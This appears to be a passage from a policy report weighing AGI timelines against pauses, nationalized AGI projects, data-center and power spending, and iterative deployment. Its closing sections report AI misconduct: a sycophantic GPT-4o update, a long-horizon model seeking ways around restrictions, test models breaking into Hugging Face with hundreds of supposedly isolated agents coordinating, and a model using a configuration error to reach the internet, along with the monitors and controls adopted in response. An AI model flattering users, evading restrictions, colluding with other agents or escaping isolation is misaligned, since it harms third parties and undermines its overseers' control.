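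Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping US-China slowdown unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation. Bostrom describes one narrow form, in which both countries would suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle. If the suspension lasted a year and lapsed unless both sides renewed it, a false alarm in 2028 would delay progress by one year instead of the seventeen until 2045. The inspectors and their equipment would have to be ready beforehand, which is worth paying for whether the danger comes in 2028 or 2045. But Bostrom warns that people who have sat through a pointless pause will be less willing to accept the next one, and if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, the pause that matters might be the third or fourth.

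## Government AGI projects and nationalization

A government project would take over or direct companies' work on more powerful AI, whereas a moratorium would stop that work. The best-known proposals are modeled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs in about three years. If transformative AI arrived in 2045, a project that began in 2027 would have to last eighteen years.

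### From contracts to nationalization

Governments can control a company's work without owning the company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how the United States does this with defense firms such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main customer, and it grants security clearances, restricts what they share with foreigners and places its own staff in their factories. It could treat AI companies the same way.

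The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that it also gives the president power over the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used that power to claim most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though every AI company would still be private. Seizing the companies outright would be harder, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

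Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts how likely a government-led project is. They counted a project as government-led if the government decides when training starts and stops and receives the finished model. The participants gave a 34% chance that such a project will build the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035.

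| Form of project | What the government does | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Coordinates or merges several laboratories | 14% |
| Contractor | Hires one willing company | 9% |
| Government laboratory | Builds the system itself from the start | 4% |
| Nationalization | Takes over one company's project partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | Forces one company to build the system | 3% |

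The participants were very unsure, with an average range of 11% to 61%. They were not asked about the 2040s. They favored the voluntary forms because the government would need the companies' staff to cooperate.

### The case for a crash program

In 2024, Aschenbrenner made the most detailed case for a single government project. In chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Superintelligence would follow by 2030. He thinks no private company can keep its models safe from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government. He also expects AI to improve so quickly that officials would have to make decisions the way generals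 do in a war.

Aschenbrenner accepts that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. He would like the government to step in a couple of years before AI starts improving itself explosively. By his reasoning, a government project to build superintelligence in 2045 should start in the early 2040s.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted AI and data-center companies to get multiyear contracts and their supplies to get the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Its definition of AGI includes surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most authors call superintelligence.

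The commission's recommendation does not include a date for AGI's arrival. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time. That argument is as strong in 2040 as in 2027, so it cannot be used to decide when to start or abandon a project.

The government has done little of this. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the president had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", but it is a task force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). It will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others, according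 to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Political debate over nationalization has grown. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) urges the American left to demand that the government expropriate AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of moving toward nationalization through federal ownership stakes. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government ownership and central control.

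### What the money would buy

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA cost 0.8% of GDP at the height of the Apollo program. Three years of spending at Apollo's rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho estimate that the government could reach 3 × 10^29 by pooling the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway.

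Berg and Ho estimated a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips alone would bring the trend forward by about one year. They assumed ample money and political support, and they warn that the small test runs needed before a large one also take time. Their estimate covers only compute, and AI progress also depends on other things.

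Gaining two years could decide a race that ends in 2029, but each year gained would cost more if transformative AI arrived in the 2040s. A project costing 0.4% of a $30 trillion economy would spend $120 billion a year, or $600 billion over five years and $2.4 trillion over twenty, ignoring economic growth. If it brought transformative AI forward by two years in both cases, each year gained would cost $300 billion with the early date and $1.2 trillion with the late one.

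The late project might not gain even two years. If AI is late because an important idea is missing, a larger training run may not supply it. Chips also wear out, so most of what the project bought in 2027 would be scrap by 2035. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. At that rate, a government that waited from 2027 until 2040 would get about 30 times as much computing power for its money.

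A long race to build the most would also favor China. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, note that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. This advantage would matter more the longer the race lasted, while an American head start in chips would matter less.

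### Five presidential elections

A project that began in 2027 would face one presidential election if it finished in 2030 and five if it finished in 2045. If each winner had a one-in-four chance of canceling or redirecting the project, it would have a 75% chance of avoiding both through 2030 and a 24% chance through 2045. Multiyear contracts would help for a few years, but a new Congress could decline to renew them.

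The project might also survive through political influence after it had fallen behind private or foreign competitors. Bostrom notes that defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. An AI project that did the same could become almost impossible to close.

### Secrets, staff and technical bets

Aschenbrenner's project would vet its researchers intensively, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. These measures would help guard against espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Many researchers might accept such conditions for three years of national emergency, but few would want to work under them for a whole career. Four participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop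 already considered government laboratories far behind the companies, above all in talent. Another participant thought that military control might exclude the many foreign researchers who work on frontier AI.

Secrets also become harder to keep as time passes. A team of 300 that replaced a tenth of its members each year would have shared its secrets with 450 people after five years and 900 after twenty. The Manhattan Project's secrets leaked, and the Soviet Union tested a copy of an American bomb in 1949, four years after the project's first test.

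Chessen and Martell think secrecy would also make the public distrust AI. They compare AI with nuclear power, which has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. If transformative AI is two decades away, most of the benefit in the meantime will come from ordinary people and businesses using weaker AI, so public distrust could do more harm than a leak.

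A single project could also spend many years on the wrong technical approach, as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project did in the 1980s. This matters little if current methods are about to produce AGI, but if they are missing something, several competing laboratories are more likely to find it than one institution whose managers have built their careers on the existing approach. A central project can avoid this by funding several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work. AI companies also tend to copy one another, and a public funder could support unpopular ideas that will not earn money soon. But the project would have to keep funding these alternatives for twenty years while Congress asked why it was paying for approaches that had not produced anything.

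### Power without an emergency

Aschenbrenner's best argument for state control is that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, while the special arrangements for governing AI laboratories failed their first test. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise warns that a chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the company's board and become a dictator in practice.

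The restraints on government power work only if enough people know what the government is doing and can refuse to take part. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. AGI could also do much of the work of intelligence agencies, police forces and armies, leaving fewer people whose refusal would matter. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, which would do more to reduce secrecy than to preserve people's ability to block the project by refusing.

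If superintelligence arrived in 2030, the project would hold its unusual powers for only a few years before the emergency that justified them. If it arrived in 2045, at least three more presidents would inherit a secret agency with the country's best AI, which would be useful for surveillance and propaganda long before it was transformative. The workshop participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would run such a project. If the government had also claimed most of the chips, no outside laboratory could build a comparable system or check the agency's reports about its own.

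Taylor's estimates of the risk of an American coup are lower for later dates partly because the country has longer to prepare. But a secret project that had been running since 2027 could use those same years to become harder to control, so the lower estimates do not remove this worry.

### What a government could do with the extra years

These drawbacks mostly come from starting a project too early. A government that started one in the 2040s could have spent the preceding years training technical staff, writing laws and giving inspectors experience with weaker systems. In their Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill expect government control to become more likely as timelines lengthen. The workshop offers some support, since four of its eleven participants thought that if transformative AI arrived early, a slow-moving government would have no time to act.

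This expectation could be wrong. Electricity, steel and jet engines all became essential to armies, but the American government mostly bought them from private industry and kept only the final military uses secret. It might treat AI the same way if AI had spread gradually through the economy for twenty years, and by then many businesses would have reason to resist a takeover. *AGI and World Government* predicts that a government would take over a private AGI project anyway, but hastily and without involving other countries. If that is right, planning a project well in advance would be useful even if nobody should start it yet.

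### Open investment and an Apollo program

Bostrom's alternative leaves AGI development to companies and lets people and governments around the world buy shares in them. In one version, a single company sells up to 20% of its shares to any one country, and some classes of shares carry more votes than others. The American government sets safety rules and can halt dangerous work, but it promises not to nationalize the company. Some of the company's data centers could be abroad, where other governments might seize them if the United States broke its promise. Bostrom argues that this is fairer than an American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. It would also give rivals a reason to invest in the company instead of racing to build AGI themselves.

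He considers the model especially attractive if AGI is near, because it relies on existing companies and property law. Much of it would also suit a later arrival, since it needs little public money, companies can support themselves by selling ordinary AI, and shareholders' rights tend to outlast government programs. Its main weakness over twenty years is the government's promise not to take over, which a later Congress could repeal. If legal and technical barriers made the promise binding, the government could not take over even if that had become the safest course.

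Chessen and Martell prefer an open, civilian program modeled on Apollo. It would pay for AI education, safety research, shared data, new power plants and alternatives to the transformer. They put Apollo's cost at about 0.4% of GDP, half of Berg and Ho's figure. Even at that rate, a similar program would cost around $2 trillion over twenty years, but much of the spending would bring benefits long before AGI. Open research would also help China. That is a serious drawback if AGI is two years away, but a much smaller one if it is twenty years away.

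An Apollo-style program would therefore suit the 2040s better than a Manhattan-style one, though it would probably be a fraction of Apollo's size. President Kennedy gave Apollo less than nine years to reach a goal anyone could recognize, and NASA's budget still began to fall before the first landing. Funding would be harder to sustain for a program with no agreed endpoint.

### What to start now

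Government expertise in AI is worth building whether transformative AI arrives in 2029 or 2045. Officials who can test AI systems can help regulate companies, and they could check a government project if one began. Security standards for AI companies are also worth having now, because spying is already a problem and companies can protect their models without moving researchers to a secret site.

Aschenbrenner thinks proposals to give academics a few hundred million dollars' worth of computing power distract from superintelligence. But even $300 million every year for twenty years would total $6 billion, or 0.25% of the $2.4 trillion project, and it would let universities study approaches that companies neglect.

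Merging the laboratories, claiming the country's chips and confining researchers make sense only when transformative AI is probably a few years away, because these measures gain a year or two at most and become more costly and dangerous the longer they last. Congress could write the law for a national project in advance, with powers that lapse after two years unless it renews them. A president might be tempted to use the law too early, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that confident talk of an imminent American project could lead other countries to start their own. But without such a law, if AI arrived suddenly, the president would have to improvise a project under emergency powers, with few rules about who could control it or when it had to end.

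## Data centers and power plants built for near-term AGI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other capital equipment. A government project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would spend about a sixth as much. On their October earnings calls, Amazon and Google cited customer demand to justify the spending and never mentioned superintelligence. But some plans for the AI transition call for the same construction because whoever has the most computing power when AGI arrives could run the most AI workers and research experiments, and so extend their lead.

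In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, and he wanted the largest data centers to be built in the United States. Electricity is the urgent part because a new power line can take longer to build than the data center it serves, so a country that waits for AGI before starting on the power line will be too late. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, most of what companies are buying now will be scrap by then.

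### Spending and electricity demand

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a tally of their earnings reports. For the full year, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion, and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would make Aschenbrenner's forecast about right.

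In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that this is double what they use now. The projection would change if governments changed their policies, because it comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the spending behind this growth at $4 trillion and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

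Independent forecasters expected growth on a similar scale. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel in late 2025 about data centers of at least 100 megawatts, which had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. Some panelists thought the construction was a bubble.

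### How long each part lasts

Alphabet, Google's parent company, said about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centers, whose parts last seven to 40 years.

People dispute the six-year lifespan because it affects reported profits. A company spreads the price of its servers over their expected life, so $100 billion of servers lowers yearly profit by $16.7 billion if they last six years and by $33.3 billion if they last three. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued that year that AI chips stay useful for only two or three years and that the companies were overstating their profits. Both sides may be partly right, since a chip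 that is too slow for training new models can still run models that answer simple questions.

The dispute over how long chips last hardly matters if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s. If a chip bought in 2026 lasts five years, its owner will replace it in 2031, 2036 and 2041. A six-year life also means three replacements before 2045, and a three-year life means six. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, a rival that bought nothing until 2041 could match a $500 billion purchase from 2026 for about $10 billion.

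Data center buildings last longer than the chips inside them, but they may not suit later chips. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and projects another fourfold rise by 2027. A single rack can already weigh more than a pickup truck. A hall with floors and cooling designed for 2026 racks might need rebuilding for those of 2041.

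| Part | Usual life | In 2045, if finished in 2026 | Use if AGI is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 3 to 6 years | Scrapped after three to six replacements | Ordinary AI until about 2031 |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 10 to 20 years | Worn out or near the end | Ordinary computing, if it suits newer servers |
| Building | Up to 40 years | Standing, perhaps outdated | Computing or storage |
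| Grid connection and transmission line | 40 years or more | Working | Any large electricity user nearby |
| Gas plant | 30 to 40 years | Working | General electricity supply |
| Nuclear plant | 60 years or more | Working | General electricity supply |

Chips therefore lose all of their strategic purpose, and cooling equipment loses most of it. Power plants and transmission lines might still help whoever needs to add computing power quickly in 2045, and other customers can use them in the meantime. World electricity demand will grow from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers account for about a tenth of that growth. If none of their extra demand appeared, growth in other uses would make up for it in about six months.

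But that is a worldwide average, and a surplus in Texas cannot supply India. In the United States, total electricity demand is rising by only about 2% a year, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, and data centers are a major reason. Electric vehicles, air conditioners and heat pumps would absorb some of an American surplus, but more slowly. Surplus capacity at gas plants built on data center sites would be even harder to absorb, because those without a grid connection cannot sell power to anyone else. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. To supply a data center reliably, they need 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses.

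### Whether ordinary AI can pay for it

Demand for AI is growing very quickly. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36% even as the company added expensive equipment. Some of that revenue comes from AI developers that pay partly with investors' money, so it may overstate what final customers would pay.

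We roughly estimate that the four companies' $730 billion of investment in 2026 must bring in about $140 billion a year, after running costs, to give investors a 10% return. This assumes that all four split their spending between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, and that servers last six years and buildings twenty on average. If servers last only three years, the figure is about $220 billion. Google Cloud alone is earning operating income at a rate of $44 billion a year after depreciation, so ordinary AI could plausibly pay for one such year of investment.

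It is harder to pay for twenty of them. If the companies spent $730 billion every year until 2045, they would eventually need to earn about $1.25 trillion a year after running costs, or roughly 1% of the world's current GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in yearly revenue in July, before subtracting any costs. AI would not have to be transformative to earn $1.25 trillion, but it would have to become one of the world's most profitable products and stay expensive enough to keep its profits. (The estimate is somewhat too high because some of the spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI.)

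More efficient AI could help or hurt the companies building data centers. Meta says its AI product Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, and expects to make it profitable by cutting that cost more than tenfold in a year. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. The data centers will stay full if people keep finding uses that need more computing power, but otherwise companies could have far more of it than they can sell.

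The companies can no longer pay for everything out of current income. In the year to September, the four had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. Alphabet made a profit of $26.5 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet has also committed to $1.08 trillion of future payments, some due after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

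In April the IEA warned that the construction had become sensitive to financial market sentiment, which worsened in the autumn. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters wrote that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-center construction. The fall came a week after reports of strong demand, so it is better evidence that financing will become more expensive than that customers are losing interest. If investors who bet on early AGI pull back, more expensive financing could slow the growth in computing power and so help delay AGI.

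### Who pays if demand falls short

Shareholders would bear the first losses. The four companies have large businesses besides AI, so they could probably survive writing off a lot of equipment, but smaller firms that borrow to buy chips and rent them out might not.

Lenders and outside investors are more exposed than they used to be. Meta is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion or so, and they would still own most of the buildings if Meta left. Meta has guaranteed part of the Louisiana site's value for its first 16 years, until about 2045.

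Loans backed by chips are riskier still. If new chips offer 30% more performance for the same price each year, a three-year-old chip is worth at most about 46% of what it cost. A borrower who repays a five-year loan in equal parts owes 40% after three years, so the lender is just covered. On a ten-year loan, the borrower still owes 70%.

Electricity customers can lose money if a data center closes early or never opens. Regulators usually let a utility recover the cost of a new plant or power line, plus a return, from its customers over several decades, so the remaining customers pay the data center's share. The IEA points out that developers often request larger grid connections than their data centers need at first, and that nobody knows how much power the data centers will eventually draw. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulator approved three gas plants to supply Meta's site. Meta agreed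 to pay for them for 15 years, but such plants usually run for 30 or more. If the utility spreads the cost evenly over 30 years, half will still be unrecovered when the contract ends in about 2044.

Taxpayers share the risk through tax breaks. Virginia exempts data-center equipment from sales tax, which cost the state and its local governments more than $900 million in fiscal year 2023. The exemption applies again each time a company replaces its servers.

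Contracts can move much of this risk back to the builder. Since July 2025, American Electric Power's Ohio utility has required new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. Developers' requests for power fell from about 30 gigawatts before the rule to 13 afterwards. Some serious projects may have gone elsewhere, but many of the requests were probably speculative.

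Even this contract is too short if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s. A data center that signed in 2026 could leave in 2038, decades before its power line wore out. A regulator could require the data center to pay off the whole line in those 12 years. At 8% interest, the yearly payment would be about 58% higher than if the cost were spread over 40 years. Companies could probably afford that, since the chips in a large data center cost far more than its grid connection.

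### Fiber and nuclear power

American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in their networks in the five years after 1996, mostly with borrowed money. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but it was doubling about once a year. Engineers meanwhile found ways to send many more signals through each strand of fiber, so the companies needed less of it. By one estimate, they were using less than 3% of their fiber in 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt that year with $41 billion of debt. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network, also went bankrupt, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

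Shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses, and others then got a cheap network. Low bandwidth prices helped video sites, cloud computing and outsourcing grow in the following decade. Defenders of the AI boom cite this history to argue that even an overbuild would leave something useful behind.

Nuclear power is a less comforting precedent. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until 1973, and utilities ordered reactors expecting this to continue. Demand growth then fell by more than half, while construction costs and interest rates rose sharply. Utilities canceled about 120 of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered. Most half-built reactors were useless, though the owner of one in Midland, Michigan, spent more to convert it to a gas plant.

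Customers paid for many of the canceled reactors, but investors sometimes bore the losses, depending on the contracts. The Washington Public Power Supply System began five reactors and finished one. A federal agency had guaranteed the debt on two of the abandoned reactors, so electricity customers in the Pacific Northwest paid it off through their bills. For the other two, a court ruled that the local utilities' promises to pay were invalid, and in 1983 the system defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, leaving bondholders with the losses. The finished reactor has run since 1984 and is licensed until 2043.

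Some finished reactors have become useful for AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that had opened in 1974 and closed in 2019. A power plant that is completed and kept in good condition can serve a new purpose decades later.

Chips bought for near-term AGI would be outdated by the 2040s, even if they sat unused. Optical fiber from 2000 still works, and its owners have raised its capacity many times by changing the equipment at each end, but chip owners have no similar way to upgrade.

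Old chips could still be a bargain in the short run. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025 but uses only about $1,000 of electricity a year, including cooling, at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. If its owner went bankrupt in 2028, a university could buy it cheaply and run it for several years, until a newer chip could make much better use of the same power and space. So a crash in 2028 might give researchers cheap computing power until about 2033, but not as late as 2045.

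### What to build for an uncertain date

Governments have reason to help with power lines and power plants that other customers will need whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2045. Faster permits and more factories for transformers and gas turbines would shorten the wait for them in either case. Subsidies for chips are much harder to justify, because they help only if AGI arrives within a few years and the largest companies are already buying nearly all the chips they can get.

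The IEA also suggests giving data centers faster grid connections if they agree to use less power when supply is short. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, so utilities could connect more data centers before building new plants. That would provide computing power sooner if AGI is close, and leave electricity customers with fewer plants to pay for if it isn't. Data centers would have to install batteries or shut down some chips at busy times, which is a small burden for a company that expects to need the power by 2029.

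## Iterative deployment

Today's models will fail in many small ways long before AI becomes transformative. Iterative deployment is a plan to learn from those failures by releasing AI in steps of growing capability. The plan needs time between steps, so it should work better if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, though the benefit would be much smaller if progress stalls and then jumps.

### How OpenAI's plan has changed

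In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. By 2023 it preferred to release models and learn from how people used them. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes still do little harm. OpenAI wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get something right, and it thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. It also promised to change course if releases began to do more harm than good.

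*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives OpenAI's reasons for the shift. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of improving systems, which would let developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If AGI instead came as a sudden leap, developers could only practice for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it might still give a riskier model only to trusted users, or release tools the model had built instead of the model itself.

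Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the new document leaned toward releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI's formal rules were stricter. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company would not release a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until it had sufficiently reduced the risk, though its own leaders decided whether it had done so.

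The 2026 versions add checks before each step. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up Pachocki's idea of common capability limits, which developers could pass only with good enough safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

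### One round of the loop

In each round, the developer releases a system, watches how people use it and how it fails, and corrects it. Users, companies and regulators then adjust their habits and rules, and the developer releases the next system.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (OpenAI, 2025) concludes that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, and says it was revising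 its methods to emphasize long-term satisfaction more.

OpenAI could correct the model quickly because users noticed the problem at once and the company ran the model on its own servers. Habits and rules change much more slowly. A psychiatrist might need years to learn how daily conversations with a flattering chatbot affect patients, and a medical school would need several more to teach what was learned.

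### How many rounds fit into three years and twenty

GPT-4o had five major updates in about its first year (Willison, 2025), and just over a year passed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 (Gulf News, *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*). Laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. ChatGPT appeared in between, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. Training a doctor in the United States also takes longer, at least seven years from the start of medical school.

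The table counts complete rounds, using rough durations.

| What people revise | Time for one round | Rounds in 3 years | Rounds in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model, through updates | 3 months | 12 | 80 |
| A flagship model, through a new generation | 1 year | 3 | 20 |
| A product standard | 18 months | 2 | 13 |
| A law | 4 years | 0 | 5 |
| A physician's training | 7 years | 0 | 2 |

If transformative AI arrived in three years, developers could still correct their models a dozen times, but lawmakers could not pass a law, see how it worked and revise it. Arrival in the 2040s would therefore help legislatures and professions much more than it would help AI companies.

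How much AI changes between rounds of deployment matters more than the number of rounds. Suppose AI has to gain 100 points of capability to become transformative. At an even pace, each yearly model adds 33 points if the process takes three years and 5 points if it takes twenty. But if AI gains only 20 points in the first nineteen years and the other 80 in the last, the final step is more than twice as large as any step in the three-year case. Lawmakers would have spent nineteen years refining rules for systems unlike the transformative one. Some of what they learned would still help, such as how to investigate an accident, but they would have lost most of the advantage of a late arrival. This could happen if transformative AI is late because researchers are missing an idea.

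### Cars and prescriptions

Waymo first offered driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in 2020 and added freeways about five years later. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. But California barred them from freeways on November 11, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

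Expanding in stages let Waymo withdraw from the setting where its cars had failed and keep operating elsewhere. But even 270 million miles had not prepared the cars for every roadblock. That distance is also too short to tell much about deaths, since American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles and would be expected to have only about three over 270 million.

Utah is tying physician oversight of an AI prescriber to the number of patients treated. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial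 prescriptions* (2026).

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, the figure is about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne cream, but an error that harms one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of showing up among the first 500. A popular service could also reach 500 patients within weeks, before slow side effects appear. With twenty years available, a state could require a minimum number of patients and months at each stage before allowing riskier drugs. If transformative AI were three years away, such a schedule would leave little time to try anything riskier than skin creams.

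### Break-ins during tests

By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had let some of its staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it, which OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. The company then restored limited access.

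This was a good example of the loop, but OpenAI published it on July 20, while a much worse failure was unfolding. Willison recounts that four days earlier Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had disclosed a break-in by an AI agent it could not identify. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had learned to monitor the models its employees were using but had not applied that lesson to models under evaluation, and it had deliberately left its new deployment safeguards off during the test.

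The break-in also exposed a gap in the doctrine, which mostly treats release as the start of risk. These models harmed another company during an internal test, and one of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company isolated tests more strictly and monitored far more of them, which added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Axios reported that OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for more safety testing and gave it to selected organizations before paying customers.

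OpenAI's isolation failed again on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, but this time the company's monitors caught it. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). By November the company could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use or from staff use to the public.

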